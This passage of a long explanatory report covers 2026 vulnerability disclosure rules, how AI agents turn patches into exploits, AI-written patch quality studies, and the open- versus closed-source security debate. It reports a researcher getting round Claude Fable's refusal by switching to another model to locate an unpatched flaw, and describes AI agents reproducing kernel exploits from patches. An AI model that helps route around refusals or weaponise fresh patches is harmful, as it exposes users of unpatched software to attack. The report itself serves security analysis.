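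The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale, but may delay this for security reasons.

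China's rules, in force since 1 September 2021, go much further. Companies must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, whether or not anyone is exploiting them. People who find a flaw may not normally publish it before there is a patch, and may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in a widely used open-source program, to the program's maintainers. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told officials promptly.

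Officials who hear about a flaw early can warn hospitals or power companies, and can see whether several attacks are connected. But dozens of security experts objected to a draft of the European act in an October 2023 open letter. They warned that a collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers, that governments might use the flaws for spying, and that researchers might stop reporting flaws if vendors had to pass on the details.

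Attackers seek out private collections of vulnerabilities, as happened with the Zardoz and Vendor-Sec lists. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed that someone had broken into its private bug database and read details of 53 severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla believed the attacker had used at least one of them against Firefox users. This happened even though only a small group had access to the database and everyone in it had a reason to protect it. A system that connects response teams across Europe has many more people in it.

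In China, the greater worry is that the government itself will misuse the reports. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, in the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand* (2023), traced how the ministry shares them with organisations that include the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. In 2022 Microsoft had suggested that the reporting rule was probably one reason Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days, but it inferred this from the timing and did not trace a particular report to an attack.

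The final European act addresses part of the experts' objection. It covers only flaws that somebody is already exploiting, and the 72-hour notice need only describe their general nature. Attackers would therefore learn much less from a leak than from the Chinese ministry's files. A leak could still do harm, because most of the zero-day attacks that Bilge and Dumitraş found had hit only a few computers before other attackers learned of the flaw.

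## Can a fix reach users before an exploit does?

A website is safe from the flaw Ines reported only when its owner has installed the new version of Lantern. Before that, somebody has to decide whether her report is correct (triage), write and test a patch (repair), and put the patch into a version that people can download (release). If only one of these stages gets faster, work piles up at the next.

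On 19 August 2026, the security company Wiz used AI models to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Within two days, it had confirmed that an attacker could run code on WordPress and Drupal sites without logging in. Wiz reported its findings on 24 August. The PHP team acknowledged them and began a coordinated fix on 21 September, then released patched versions on 21 October. Triage took 28 days, and repair and release took another 30. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who reproduced Wiz's timeline on his weblog, exploits had been circulating since the night before the patches came out because of a leak in the disclosure process.

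Most of the 28 days was probably waiting time. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said he usually needed 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand one security report, according to 蕃新聞's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026).

Linux has an extra stage between release and installation. Its developers fix the main version first, and other people then copy the fix into older versions and into systems built on Linux, such as Ubuntu and Android. Attackers can read the original patch throughout this stage, which often takes dozens of days (Pu, Li and colleagues, *Patch-to-PoC*, 2026). Some fixes have waited more than half a year because somebody overlooked them.

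| Stage | Recent examples |
|---|---|
| Triage | PHP: 28 days from report to acknowledgement. ImageMagick: 30 to 60 minutes to read one report |
| Repair and release | PHP: 30 days |
| Copying the fix into other versions | Linux: often dozens of days, sometimes over six months |
| Installation | Depends on each owner; these examples don't include it |

### What a patch gives away

The patch for Lantern adds two lines that check whether a picture fits into the memory set aside for it. Anyone who compares the old and new versions can see those lines and work out that the old version mishandled pictures with a false size. Attackers can do the same with closed software by comparing the two versions' machine code, which is harder to read.

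This used to take an expert hours or days. Pu's team, at the University of California, Riverside, tested how much of the work an AI agent could do. They gave it a patch for the Linux kernel and a virtual machine running the kernel as it was just before the patch. The agent could read the source code, write test programs, run them and inspect the results, but it could not search the internet. It succeeded if one of its programs crashed the kernel by triggering the flaw the patch fixed.

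The researchers used 100 flaws from a Google programme that rewards people for demonstrating Linux exploits. The agent reproduced 56 with one attempt at each, and repeated attempts raised the total to 64. The average attempt took 19 minutes and cost $4, while successful attempts averaged 12 minutes and $2.49. The model also did well on flaws reported after its training data ended, so its success did not depend only on memorised exploits.

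A crash is only a proof of concept. Taking control of the machine requires more work, and some crashes can't be turned into anything worse. But people had already shown that all 100 of these flaws were exploitable, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had produced working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel. It did so within hours, at about $2,000 per exploit, according to the Atlantic Council. That is Anthropic's own estimate, but it suggests that closed source code gives only limited protection once a patch is out.

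### How can the time to exploit be negative?

If attackers now need hours instead of weeks, the time to exploit should be falling. The Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks exploited flaws, calculates the mean time using the first detected attack on each flaw. The mean was almost two months in 2024 and 21.5 days in 2025. Geenens (2026) reported in *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* that it had fallen to minus eight hours by 23 July 2026.

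A negative mean indicates that the first attack came before publication on average. Geenens, an executive at the security company Radware, inferred from it that most of the tracked flaws were zero-days, but a mean can't show that. Suppose attackers first use nine flaws ten days after publication and a tenth 100 days before. The mean is minus one day, even though nine of the ten flaws were public before anyone attacked. The project's separate count supports his reading better, because more than 80% of the exploited flaws in it were zero-days.

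Both figures count only flaws that are known to have been exploited. If vendors publish 1,000 flaws and attackers use ten, eight of them before publication, the zero-day rate is 80%, but only 0.8% of the published flaws were exploited before publication. The owner of a typical unpatched program is in much less danger than the zero-day rate suggests.

Better patching can even lower the mean time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation. Suppose that in one year attackers exploit ten flaws five days before publication and another ten 40 days after it, for a mean of 17.5 days. The next year, website owners install patches so quickly that attackers give up on eight of the ten later flaws. The mean falls to 2.5 days, although there are fewer attacks and users are safer.

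The latest figure may also be too low because some later attacks have not happened yet. If the project groups flaws by year of publication, its 2024 average can include attacks that came a year later, while a count made in July 2026 misses any attack that comes in December. But some of the earliest attacks remain undetected, and adding long-hidden ones like those Bilge and Dumitraş found would make the mean more negative.

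The steep fall from 21.5 days to below zero is consistent with what AI agents can do in tests, but it combines two problems that need different remedies. Installing patches faster helps against attackers who work from the patch, but those who found the flaw first could only have been stopped if defenders had found it earlier. To measure whether fixes reach users before exploits do, researchers would need to look only at flaws that had a patch before any attack, and count how many machines were still unpatched when the first attack came.

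### Fixing a flaw without saying so

Developers can slow down attackers who read patches by not revealing which ones fix security flaws. For years, critics complained that the Linux kernel's developers fixed security flaws in public without marking them as security fixes. They published only a small change with an innocuous description, with no public notice and no CVE (an entry in the standard catalogue of known vulnerabilities). According to PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security testing, the official reason was that a security fix is just another fix. The practice also meant that an attacker had to find the important change among many harmless ones. Willy Tarreau's habit of removing unnecessary details from a fix's description has a similar effect.

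Other projects hid fixes inside larger changes by renaming variables or moving code at the same time. This worked because an attacker who had to read several thousand changed lines would often get tired and give up.

PentesterLab's founder, Louis Nyffenegger, argues that AI has removed this protection, because a model can read every change and pick out the few that affect security. In the Riverside figures, failed attempts cost about $6 each, so trying all 500 changes in a new version would cost an attacker roughly $3,000. But Pu and colleagues did not test such a search. They supplied only patches that fixed exploitable flaws, so we don't know how many false leads an attacker would have to follow.

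Unmarked fixes also put defenders at a disadvantage. The school that waits until the summer holidays to install updates might make an exception for an urgent security fix, but only if someone tells it that the fix is urgent. If attackers can now identify the fix anyway, omitting the label mainly misleads the school.

Attackers sometimes do not need the patch to build an exploit. Nyffenegger describes two cases from July 2026, in WordPress and the program library Fastjson, where other people built working exploits before the original researchers had published their full account. In the Fastjson case, the researchers had only mentioned publicly that a flaw existed.

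Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, had a similar experience in August. About ten minutes after a fix became public, his website began receiving requests that tried to reach files outside its public folders, according to Willison. Automated programs send websites many such requests anyway, so the timing alone does not prove that someone had read the fix. Madhavapeddy's experiment is more convincing. He gave his AI agents a rough idea of the flaw, and they found it. When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. He could have used the flaw well before the patch was public. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that "just the rumour of a security issue seems enough" for attackers to find new exploits.

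Madhavapeddy wants open-source projects to patch and release faster, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). Faster releases shorten the time during which a rumour is useful to attackers, but they help Linux users less, because most of them wait for someone else to copy the fix into their version.

Nyffenegger would make the patch itself less informative. A maintainer could rewrite the surrounding code in an earlier, ordinary release, so that the security release contains fewer clues. The maintainer could also remove the whole feature an exploit depends on instead of correcting the one faulty line. Nyffenegger also suggests asking whether a patch is safe to publish before most users have had a realistic chance to install it. His boldest idea is for the maintainer to present the fix as routine cleanup or an attempt to make the program faster.

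The first two ideas are good engineering anyway, though they take more work than a two-line patch. The cover story is harder to defend. A model can compare how the old and new code behave without using the maintainer's explanation, while honest volunteers who rely on it may review the change less carefully. They would also find it harder to recognise a malicious change with a false description. Nyffenegger himself doubts that open-source projects can solve the problem without giving up some transparency.

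### Too many reports

To release fixes faster, maintainers need time to write them. The encryption library OpenSSL received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025. That number has since risen to as many as 70, according to the project's account in Infosecurity Magazine. If each takes as long to read as an ImageMagick report, half an hour to an hour, OpenSSL's volunteers and staff would need 35 to 70 hours just to understand a month's 70 messages.

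Over 12 months, OpenSSL received a little over 400 vulnerability reports, and 43 led to a published CVE. The other nine-tenths included duplicates and real bugs with little effect on security. These reports took about as much expert attention as the real vulnerabilities, and some took more, because it can be harder to prove that a bug can't be exploited than to show that it can.

At first, people complained mostly that AI reports were nonsense. That was partly why curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January 2026. Christopher Robinson, of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Infosecurity Magazine that the problem changed in the spring, when stronger models began to produce large numbers of relevant findings. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports in ten years and then more than 40 in a single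 month. He thought about three-quarters contained something that needed attention. Needing attention is a looser standard than warranting a CVE, so his figure may be closer to OpenSSL's one in ten than it appears.

A good vulnerability report leaves a maintainer with a known flaw that he still has to fix. By June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos models had produced 23,019 findings in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the company estimated that 6,202 were of high or critical severity. Of the 1,596 vulnerabilities it had reported to 281 projects, only 97 (6%) had a patch. Risky Bulletin had given similar figures in May.

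The 6% was counted about two months after Anthropic announced the programme, when many of the reports were still well within the usual 90 days. Even so, 97 patches in two months is about 50 a month, and at that rate patching the other 1,499 would take two and a half years. Maintainers may speed up, but Anthropic still had thousands more findings to check and report.

These queues reduce the value of finding more flaws, because an early discovery helps only if the fix arrives before an attacker with a similar model finds the same flaw. The Atlantic Council therefore urged AI companies to support maintainers directly and not to use open-source projects as a testing ground. In March 2026, seven organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had given $12.5 million in grants for this work.

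### Can AI write the patches too?

An AI agent can write a patch in minutes, but a patch that stops one attack may not remove the flaw. Suppose Ines's test picture is labelled as 10 bytes but contains 10,000. An agent could make Lantern reject any picture labelled as 10 bytes. Her file would no longer crash the server, but an attacker could change the label to 11. Or the agent could make Lantern reject every picture larger than 9,000 bytes, which would stop her file but break the website for people with legitimate photographs above that size.

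*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested for both mistakes. It gave 11 AI agents 213 flaws from 32 real C or C++ projects, chosen so that the fix belonged outside the functions that were running when the program crashed. It also moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs, because models may have seen the original patches in training. On an earlier test, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own.

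| What the patched program had to do | Success rate of the three best agents |
|---|---|
| Survive the original crashing input | Over 97% |
| Survive related crashing inputs as well | 75–82% |
| Also behave correctly on normal inputs and pass the project's tests | About half |

In one example from the earlier test, part of the programming language mruby miscounted a function's arguments, and the program crashed later when another part tried to read them. The agent added a check where the program crashed. That stopped the reported crash, but the count was still wrong, and a similar operation could still crash the program. All 11 agents failed the same 67 of the 213 PatchBench tasks, and larger budgets did not help.

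Researchers at 1Password, which makes a password manager, got worse results. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious flaws disclosed between March and May 2026, each of which needed changes in several places. The models produced 6,480 patches, and the researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the real fix.

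Of the rest, 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly and 20.1% fixed it but wrongly changed what the program did. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both, according to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026, updated in October). 1Password deliberately put some wrong information in the prompts. The share of clean fixes was 31% with correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance.

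These percentages are shaky. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) points out that the two models graded their own and each other's patches, and that their grades agreed with the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. The reference answer for one Linux flaw contained a mistake that the kernel developers later corrected. The AI models repeated it in 248 patches, and the graders noticed it in only 24. The blog also gives a success rate of 65.0% with correct guidance, more than twice the figure in 1Password's updated post, so the effect of correct guidance is uncertain.

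This evidence falls well short of supporting the blog's accusation of deliberate disinformation. The grading errors it describes mostly made the AI patches look better than they were. Other choices, including difficult flaws, default settings, cost limits and misleading prompts, made them look worse. 1Password has acknowledged that its constraints may have held the models back. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, found arithmetic errors and missing references to earlier research, and noted that the security company Trail of Bits had called the test misleading. Trail of Bits helps OpenAI fix open-source software, so it has both relevant experience and an interest in the answer.

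Neither side has a good comparison with human-written patches. The kernel developers' first fix for that Linux flaw was faulty, and so was a fix that the maintainers of a web server called freenginx wrote to replace one from Trail of Bits. Two cases are too few to estimate how often human-written patches fail, but they show that the alternative to an AI patch can also be faulty.

PatchBench is the more reliable study because its researchers checked the reference patches by hand and ran the patched programs instead of having models judge the patches. It was deliberately difficult, so agents may do better on routine flaws. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) examines five other tests used for AI agents and concludes that none controls all nine of the factors it considers. For example, an agent with internet access or the project's full history may be able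 to find the real patch.

Some evidence is encouraging for defenders. Google's early work on AI patching fixed only 15% of the flaws in its own collection, according to Meta (2025), but that collection differs too much from PatchBench for a direct comparison. In the BountyBench study, the best agents were notably better at patching than at exploiting, according to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026). Engineers from Trail of Bits, working with maintainers and OpenAI's models, submitted 64 proposed code changes to 19 projects in a week, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). A proposed change is not yet a fix, and the figure comes from a participant, but few volunteers could have written as many in that time.

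Still, an attacker can use an unreliable agent more easily than a maintainer can. The attacker knows the agent's program worked if it crashes the test machine, and can run the agent again if it doesn't. It is harder for a maintainer to tell whether a patch closes every route to the flaw without breaking anything else. Anthropic told 1Password that checking patches had become harder to keep up with than producing them. It recommended testing patches by running them, with human experts making the final decision.

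### Sending a fix with the report

Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub tried to relieve maintainers of some of this checking. Microsoft already had MDASH, an AI system that searches code for flaws. Some of its agents flag suspicious code, others argue against those findings, and others try to prove that the remaining flaws are real. MDASH found 16 of the Windows flaws that Microsoft fixed in May 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft's MDASH AI System Finds 16 Windows Flaws Fixed in Patch Tuesday* (2026).

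*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how the companies in the open-source pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects. A Microsoft model did the first search, and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each flaw by hand and worked out a fix, spending about two days on each project. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those fixes had reached an official release, according to 蕃新聞.

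This is a much better repair rate than Anthropic's 6%, but the comparison isn't fair because Microsoft chose six projects that already received money from a GitHub security fund, while Anthropic's count came from 281 projects at an early stage. Nobody sent similar projects the same findings without the suggested fixes, so the pilot can't show how much the fixes helped. It does show that the human work still takes the most time. At two days a project, the same team would need about 560 days for 281 projects.

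The difference between 55 and 14 is the 41 flaws that the maintainers had fixed but not yet put into an official release. If they made those changes in public, attackers could study them before ordinary users could install them. A project that fixes flaws faster without releasing faster may give attackers more time.

### Who should get the fix first?

When many products contain the same flaw, one release can't protect everybody. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a five-stage plan that OpenAI drew up after the PHP case. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners first confirm the flaw, build a fix and use AI models to look for ways around it. They then tell some affected organisations early so that, for example, a hosting company might test a temporary defence while a security company writes filters that block the attack. They tell governments next, then a wider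 group of distributors and operators. After the patch is public, the responders help people install it.

The maintainers decide who gets early access based on how many others an organisation protects, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep a secret. Some participants might receive only signs of an attack to look for, while others get a working exploit.

The PHP leak shows the risk of telling more people about a flaw, especially now that a rumour may be enough for an attacker with a good model to find it. To limit the harm, OpenAI revises the disclosure timetable if a flaw leaks or attackers start using it. It has asked maintainers and others how long flaws should stay secret and how to weigh the benefit of early warnings against the risk of leaks.

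Several coalitions formed in 2026 to share the work. The Linux Foundation announced Akrites at the end of June, with partners including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It is meant to give open-source projects a shared team to respond to reports and a standard process for coordinated disclosure. In July, the American government launched Gold Eagle, which is supposed to create a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The cybersecurity agency CISA, the Treasury, the Department of Defense and private companies are due to take part. Both announcements described plans, so the two efforts should be judged by how many flaws they get fixed and how quickly those fixes reach users. A central collection of unfixed flaws would also be a much more valuable target for attackers than the Zardoz archives.

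Athena, a coalition led by the software company Chainguard, patches flaws privately and gives its members the repaired programs before the public learns of the flaws. In July, Chainguard said that Athena had processed over 40,000 vulnerabilities, which does not necessarily mean that it had fixed them all. If the public fix has to wait, non-members remain exposed for longer, and any member could study the repaired program to identify the original flaw.

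Fixes can also be delayed when banks and other large companies stay on an old version of a program, as they often do because a new one might break their systems. IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, backed by $5 billion and 20,000 engineers, writes a fix for the version they use and sends them the finished program. Its most tailored service was at first available only to founding partners, but IBM has offered a more general one free to more than 185 universities and 100 charities and research institutes.

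A fix doesn't protect a system if its owner never installs it. OpenAI has suggested continuously scanning the whole internet for vulnerable systems, then either warning their owners or patching the systems directly. It also asked whether governments or operators should be allowed to use a vulnerability to regain access to systems they own or manage and repair them. This could protect systems that are never updated, but whoever made the repair would have to be sure of the patch, since there might be nobody monitoring the system to notice if it broke something.

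## Is open-source software safer than closed software?

Supporters of open source have long held that people notice flaws sooner in public code. Their slogan comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who wrote in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds.

In a longer and weaker version of the claim, Raymond wrote that if a program has enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost every problem and the fix will be obvious to somebody. Torvalds told him that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who sees the fix, and that finding it is harder. Raymond was thinking more of a thousand volunteers who try each new release and trace whatever goes wrong than of people who read code.

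He pointed out that Linux ran for months or even years without crashing. This is good evidence about bugs that get in users' way, but ordinary use may never trigger a security flaw. Someone has to look for such flaws, and a licence that lets everyone read the code doesn't require anyone to look for them. In *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure*, Schneier recalled warning in 1999 that he could name a dozen open-source security libraries nobody had ever evaluated, although very good engineers had examined the security code in Linux. GitHub, the website where most open-source projects host their code, later found that flaws in libraries went unnoticed for four years on average.

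Some supporters compare open source to peer review in science. Härtig and colleagues give the usual reply that scientists wait for expert review before relying on a result, while people start using a program immediately and most never look at the code.

### Four well-known flaws

In July 2000, the software company Borland published the source code of InterBase, a database program used by Boeing, Nokia and the Boston Stock Exchange. On 18 December, a programmer on Firebird, an offshoot of InterBase, found a back door with the username "politically" and the password "correct" (Shankland, 2001, *Security hole found in Borland database*). Borland's staff had added the account so that one part of the program could communicate with another. Shankland dated it to 1994, while FreeBSD's *interbase contains remote backdoor* (2001) gives 1992. The back door had therefore been in the closed code for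 at least six years, and it was found about five months after Borland published the code.

Of the four cases, this one supports openness best, but the discovery depended on the Firebird team, who were preparing their own release and had a reason to go through the code. An attacker could have found the password just as easily during those five months, or even earlier, because the compiled program also contained it in plain text, according to CERT/CC's *Interbase Server Contains Compiled-in Back Door Account* (2001). CERT/CC had received no reports of attacks, but that is weak evidence that none occurred, since an intruder with a working password looks much like a legitimate user.

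Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw of 2014, resembled the one in Lantern. Anyone could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server filled the rest of its reply with whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords and keys. The flaw affected about 18% of secure websites, according to *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*. It had been in the public code for over two years, and very few people reviewed that code even though OpenSSL had an enormous number of users.

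In *Are All Bugs Shallow?*, the security company Mend defended Raymond by blaming the way open-source projects are run. That may be right about OpenSSL, but it makes his law impossible to test, because any long-lived flaw can be explained by too few people reviewing the code.

In 2021, an Alibaba Cloud engineer reported Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a component that programs use to record events. An attacker could type a line containing an instruction into a login form, for example. When the program recorded the line, Log4j followed the instruction, fetched code from the attacker's server and ran it. The feature that allowed this had been in the public code since 2013. It worked as its programmers intended, so a reviewer who checked only for mistakes, and not for how an attacker might use the feature, could have approved it.

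Log4Shell also makes it harder to compare open and closed software, because many closed products contained the open-source library Log4j. The Atlantic Council notes that one defect in a widely reused component can spread throughout the software that depends on it. Customers of a closed product may not know which components it contains.

In the fourth case, somebody added the flaw deliberately. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Andres Freund (2024) reported a back door in xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems. The attacker had hidden most of the malicious code in files that looked like test data. These files were in the public repository (the online store of a project's code), but the line that activated them was only in the release archives, the bundles that Linux distributors download. A volunteer who read everything in the repository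 would not have seen that line. When a distributor compiled xz, the line started a script that inserted the hidden code. On some systems, this code took over part of the login check in SSH, the program administrators use to control servers remotely.

Freund noticed that SSH logins were using too much processing power and that a refused login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He was not a security researcher, but he traced the delay to xz and worked out how the back door got there. Most distributors had not yet put the affected versions into their stable releases.

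The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, had spent about two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer. Anthony Liguori (2024), replying to Freund the same day, concluded that the attacker also had the key that certifies xz's releases as genuine. Opponents of open source can fairly say that a company would have checked a new programmer's identity. But Borland knew who its employees were, and they still put a back door in InterBase. Supporters can point out that Freund needed nobody's permission to investigate and could compare the archive with the repository. However, he might never have looked if the hidden code hadn't slowed a program by half a second, a delay he could have noticed in closed software too.

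### Comparing whole products

People know about these four cases because somebody found the flaws. A back door still hidden in a closed program doesn't appear on any list of examples, so famous flaws can't show which kind of software is safer.

Guido Schryen tried a more systematic comparison of 17 widely used packages, eight open and nine closed. He chose products that do similar jobs, such as Firefox and Internet Explorer, collected their vulnerabilities published up to the beginning of 2009, and checked by hand whether the vendors had patched each one.

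| Median across packages | Open source | Closed source |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of published flaws, from 0 to 10 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Share of published flaws that were highly severe | 30% | 46% |
| Share of published flaws still unpatched | 18% | 30% |

Schryen found no statistically significant difference in severity between flaws in open and closed software, and concluded that the vendor's policy mattered more than whether the code was open. His figures for Microsoft support this. The company had left 4% of the flaws in Office 2003 unpatched, but about two-thirds of those in its browser and e-mail program. With that much variation within one closed-source company, customers can infer very little from the fact that a program is closed.

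Schryen's sample of 17 packages was too small to show that open and closed software are equally safe. Only a very large difference would pass a statistical test with so few packages, and open source did better on all three measures. The difference in the share of highly severe flaws narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). The open-source packages were also more consistent, each with between 12% and 26% of its flaws unpatched. Schryen thought open development might prevent extremely bad patching. Arora and his colleagues had found that open-source vendors patched faster, which is compatible with Schryen's result because he did not measure speed.

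These products are now very old, and little comparable work has followed. For DCMS's *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI*, the University of Greenwich screened 14,561 academic records from 2020 to 2026, and only 43 met its criteria. Those 43 cover open-source AI as well as ordinary software, so few are likely to compare open and closed products directly.

### Why counting flaws doesn't work

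A program with more published vulnerabilities can be safer than one with fewer, because the count depends partly on how many people look for flaws. Suppose Lantern, an open-source program, has 100 flaws, and researchers find and publish 40, which the maintainer fixes. A closed rival has 200 flaws, but few people examine it, and its vendor publishes and fixes only ten. Lantern has four times as many published vulnerabilities, but it has 60 flaws left while its rival has 190.

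In Schryen's data, nobody published a flaw in IBM's DB2 database for 460 days after its release, or in the open-source web server Apache 2 for 367 days. The code may have been good, nobody may have looked for flaws, or people may have found some and kept them private. The first ten flaws listed for one Oracle database all appeared on the same day, which probably reflects when somebody decided to publish them more than when anyone found them.

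Developers also count flaws differently. For years, Linux's developers fixed flaws without labelling them, but in 2024 they began giving a CVE number to almost any bug fix that might affect security. The number of recorded Linux flaws jumped, though Linux had not become more dangerous. Comparing vendors by their number of recorded flaws therefore favours those that silently fix what their own staff find over those that publish everything.

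Scorecard, a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, rates how developers work. According to the Atlantic Council, it checks, among other things, whether a project signs its releases, has maintainers from more than one organisation, and uses automated security tests. These are sensible precautions, but somebody still has to show that projects with high scores suffer fewer successful attacks.

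### Paying people to look

After Heartbleed, large technology companies started paying for some of the work that Raymond had expected volunteers to do. In 2014, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, through which companies such as Google and Microsoft paid developers to work on OpenSSL and other neglected projects.

Since 2016, Google has also run OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes important open-source programs and reports crashes to their maintainers. According to Google, by May 2025 the service had helped them find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects. This is far more systematic than relying on volunteers to look for flaws. Looking for crashes is a good way to find mistakes like Heartbleed, but it would probably have missed Log4Shell, which did not cause programs to crash.

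Open-source programs can still contain many flaws after years of automated testing. Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model on about 1,000 such projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection, with roughly 7,000 places where input enters a program. The model caused 595 crashes and took control of a fully patched program in ten cases, according to the Czech technology site Root.cz's *Britové se bojí Mythosu a mění pravidla pro veřejné repozitáře*. Not every crash is a vulnerability, and these are the company's own results.

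A closed-source company can pay for the same work on its own code, as Microsoft does. Openness also lets an outsider such as Google pay for it, even when the project has no money. A small company with closed code and no security budget has neither source of funding.

### Cal.com and NHS England close their code

In 2026, some organisations decided that AI had made public code too dangerous. Cal.com, which makes software for scheduling meetings, announced on 14 April that it was closing its code after five years. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, co-founder Bailey Pumfleet (2026) compared open source to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". He wrote that finding a flaw used to take a skilled hacker a lot of time, but that anyone could now have an AI model search the code systematically. The next day he wrote on LinkedIn that "Open source is dead", according to the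 news site FOSS Force.

Pumfleet's best argument is that the new AI security tools each found different vulnerabilities, so it was hard to know what was really secure. Cal.com could run several tools and fix everything they found, but an attacker with another tool might still find something the others had missed.

His example doesn't support his argument as well. He cited a 27-year-old flaw that AI had found in "the BSD kernel". The website It's FOSS pointed out that Claude Mythos had found the flaw in OpenBSD and that the developers had since patched it. So AI also helped the defenders of an open-source system, although the flaw's age counts against the belief that many eyes find everything.

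Cal.com had also rewritten important parts of the version its customers used, including the code that handles logins and data. The public code was therefore already a poor guide for attackers, and outside reviewers had not been checking all the code customers relied on. The company still publishes a separate version, Cal.diy, for hobbyists.

NHS England, which runs digital services for the English health service, made a much larger change. On 29 April it ordered its teams to make all their code repositories private by 11 May, unless its Engineering Board approved an exception. The order mentioned Mythos. A spokesperson said the restriction was temporary, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). Saif Abed, a cybersecurity consultant, called the restriction a sensible temporary step but said NHS England should then publish an assessment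 of the threat and fund a plan to deal with it.

The warning had come from the Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit that had used Mythos to find flaws in open-source software used across the NHS. Its director, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, told the trade journal HSJ (2026) that restricting access to the code "will not improve security". He said the flaws were not unique to the NHS. If the same flaws are in other people's public code, attackers can find them there even if the NHS restricts access to its own repositories.

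Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at the health service's digital unit, argued in *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026) that it was too late to hide the code because others had already copied it. OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026) reports that independent researchers had archived it. The Free Software Foundation Europe made a similar point in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) and added that attackers could still examine the running systems.

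These critics are right about the code that was public in May. Their case is weaker for code written later, because an archive from May doesn't include it. The old copies become less useful to attackers the longer NHS England keeps its repositories private. The FSFE responds that future code will be safer if outsiders can examine it, but this depends on whether anyone actually examines it.

On 14 May, the Government Digital Service published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, which tells departments to keep their code open by default. The service accepted that source code speeds up an attacker's work and that AI may increase this advantage, but considered the advantage small compared with the danger of leaving flaws unpatched. A department that wants to close some code should name the likely attacker, explain what they would gain from publication, and describe a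 realistic path to harm. It should also review the decision periodically, because closed code becomes harder to reopen as programmers take less care to keep it fit for publication.

That is a better test than a general fear of AI, and NHS England has published no such analysis. Johannes Näder's *Public code does not stay public by itself* (2026) reports that about a third of the repositories of four NHS-related organisations disappeared from public view between May and 23 November, including at least 152 since the beginning of September. Näder campaigns for public code, but anyone can check which repositories have disappeared.

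### Can AI see through compiled code?

Eden also claimed that AI tools are "just as effective" against closed software, because they can analyse compiled programs and probe websites. Vendors normally sell a program only in compiled form, as machine code without the names and comments that help a person understand it. If AI tools can analyse machine code as easily as source code, keeping the source secret no longer hides much.

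Eden gave no measurements, and neither did the Government Digital Service when it called the benefit of having the source code "incremental". Anthropic's exploits for the Windows kernel show that a model can attack a mostly closed system, but Microsoft had already disclosed those flaws, so the model had some idea of where to look. The exploits don't show how well a model can find unknown flaws in a large compiled program. To measure how much source code helps, researchers could give a model the same programs with and without it, on the same budget, and count the flaws the model finds.

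How much AI reduces the handicap attackers face with closed software matters more than whether it can help them at all. In the model by Härtig and colleagues, if AI cuts that handicap from tenfold to twofold, a closed project needs five or six times as many defenders. Secrecy would still help, but much less than before.

Cal.com's hosted service and many NHS systems run on their owners' computers, so attackers have no compiled copy to study. Closing the source therefore hides more of a hosted service than of a program anyone can download, provided the hidden parts are new and the owner is watching for attacks.

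### Attacks on package registries

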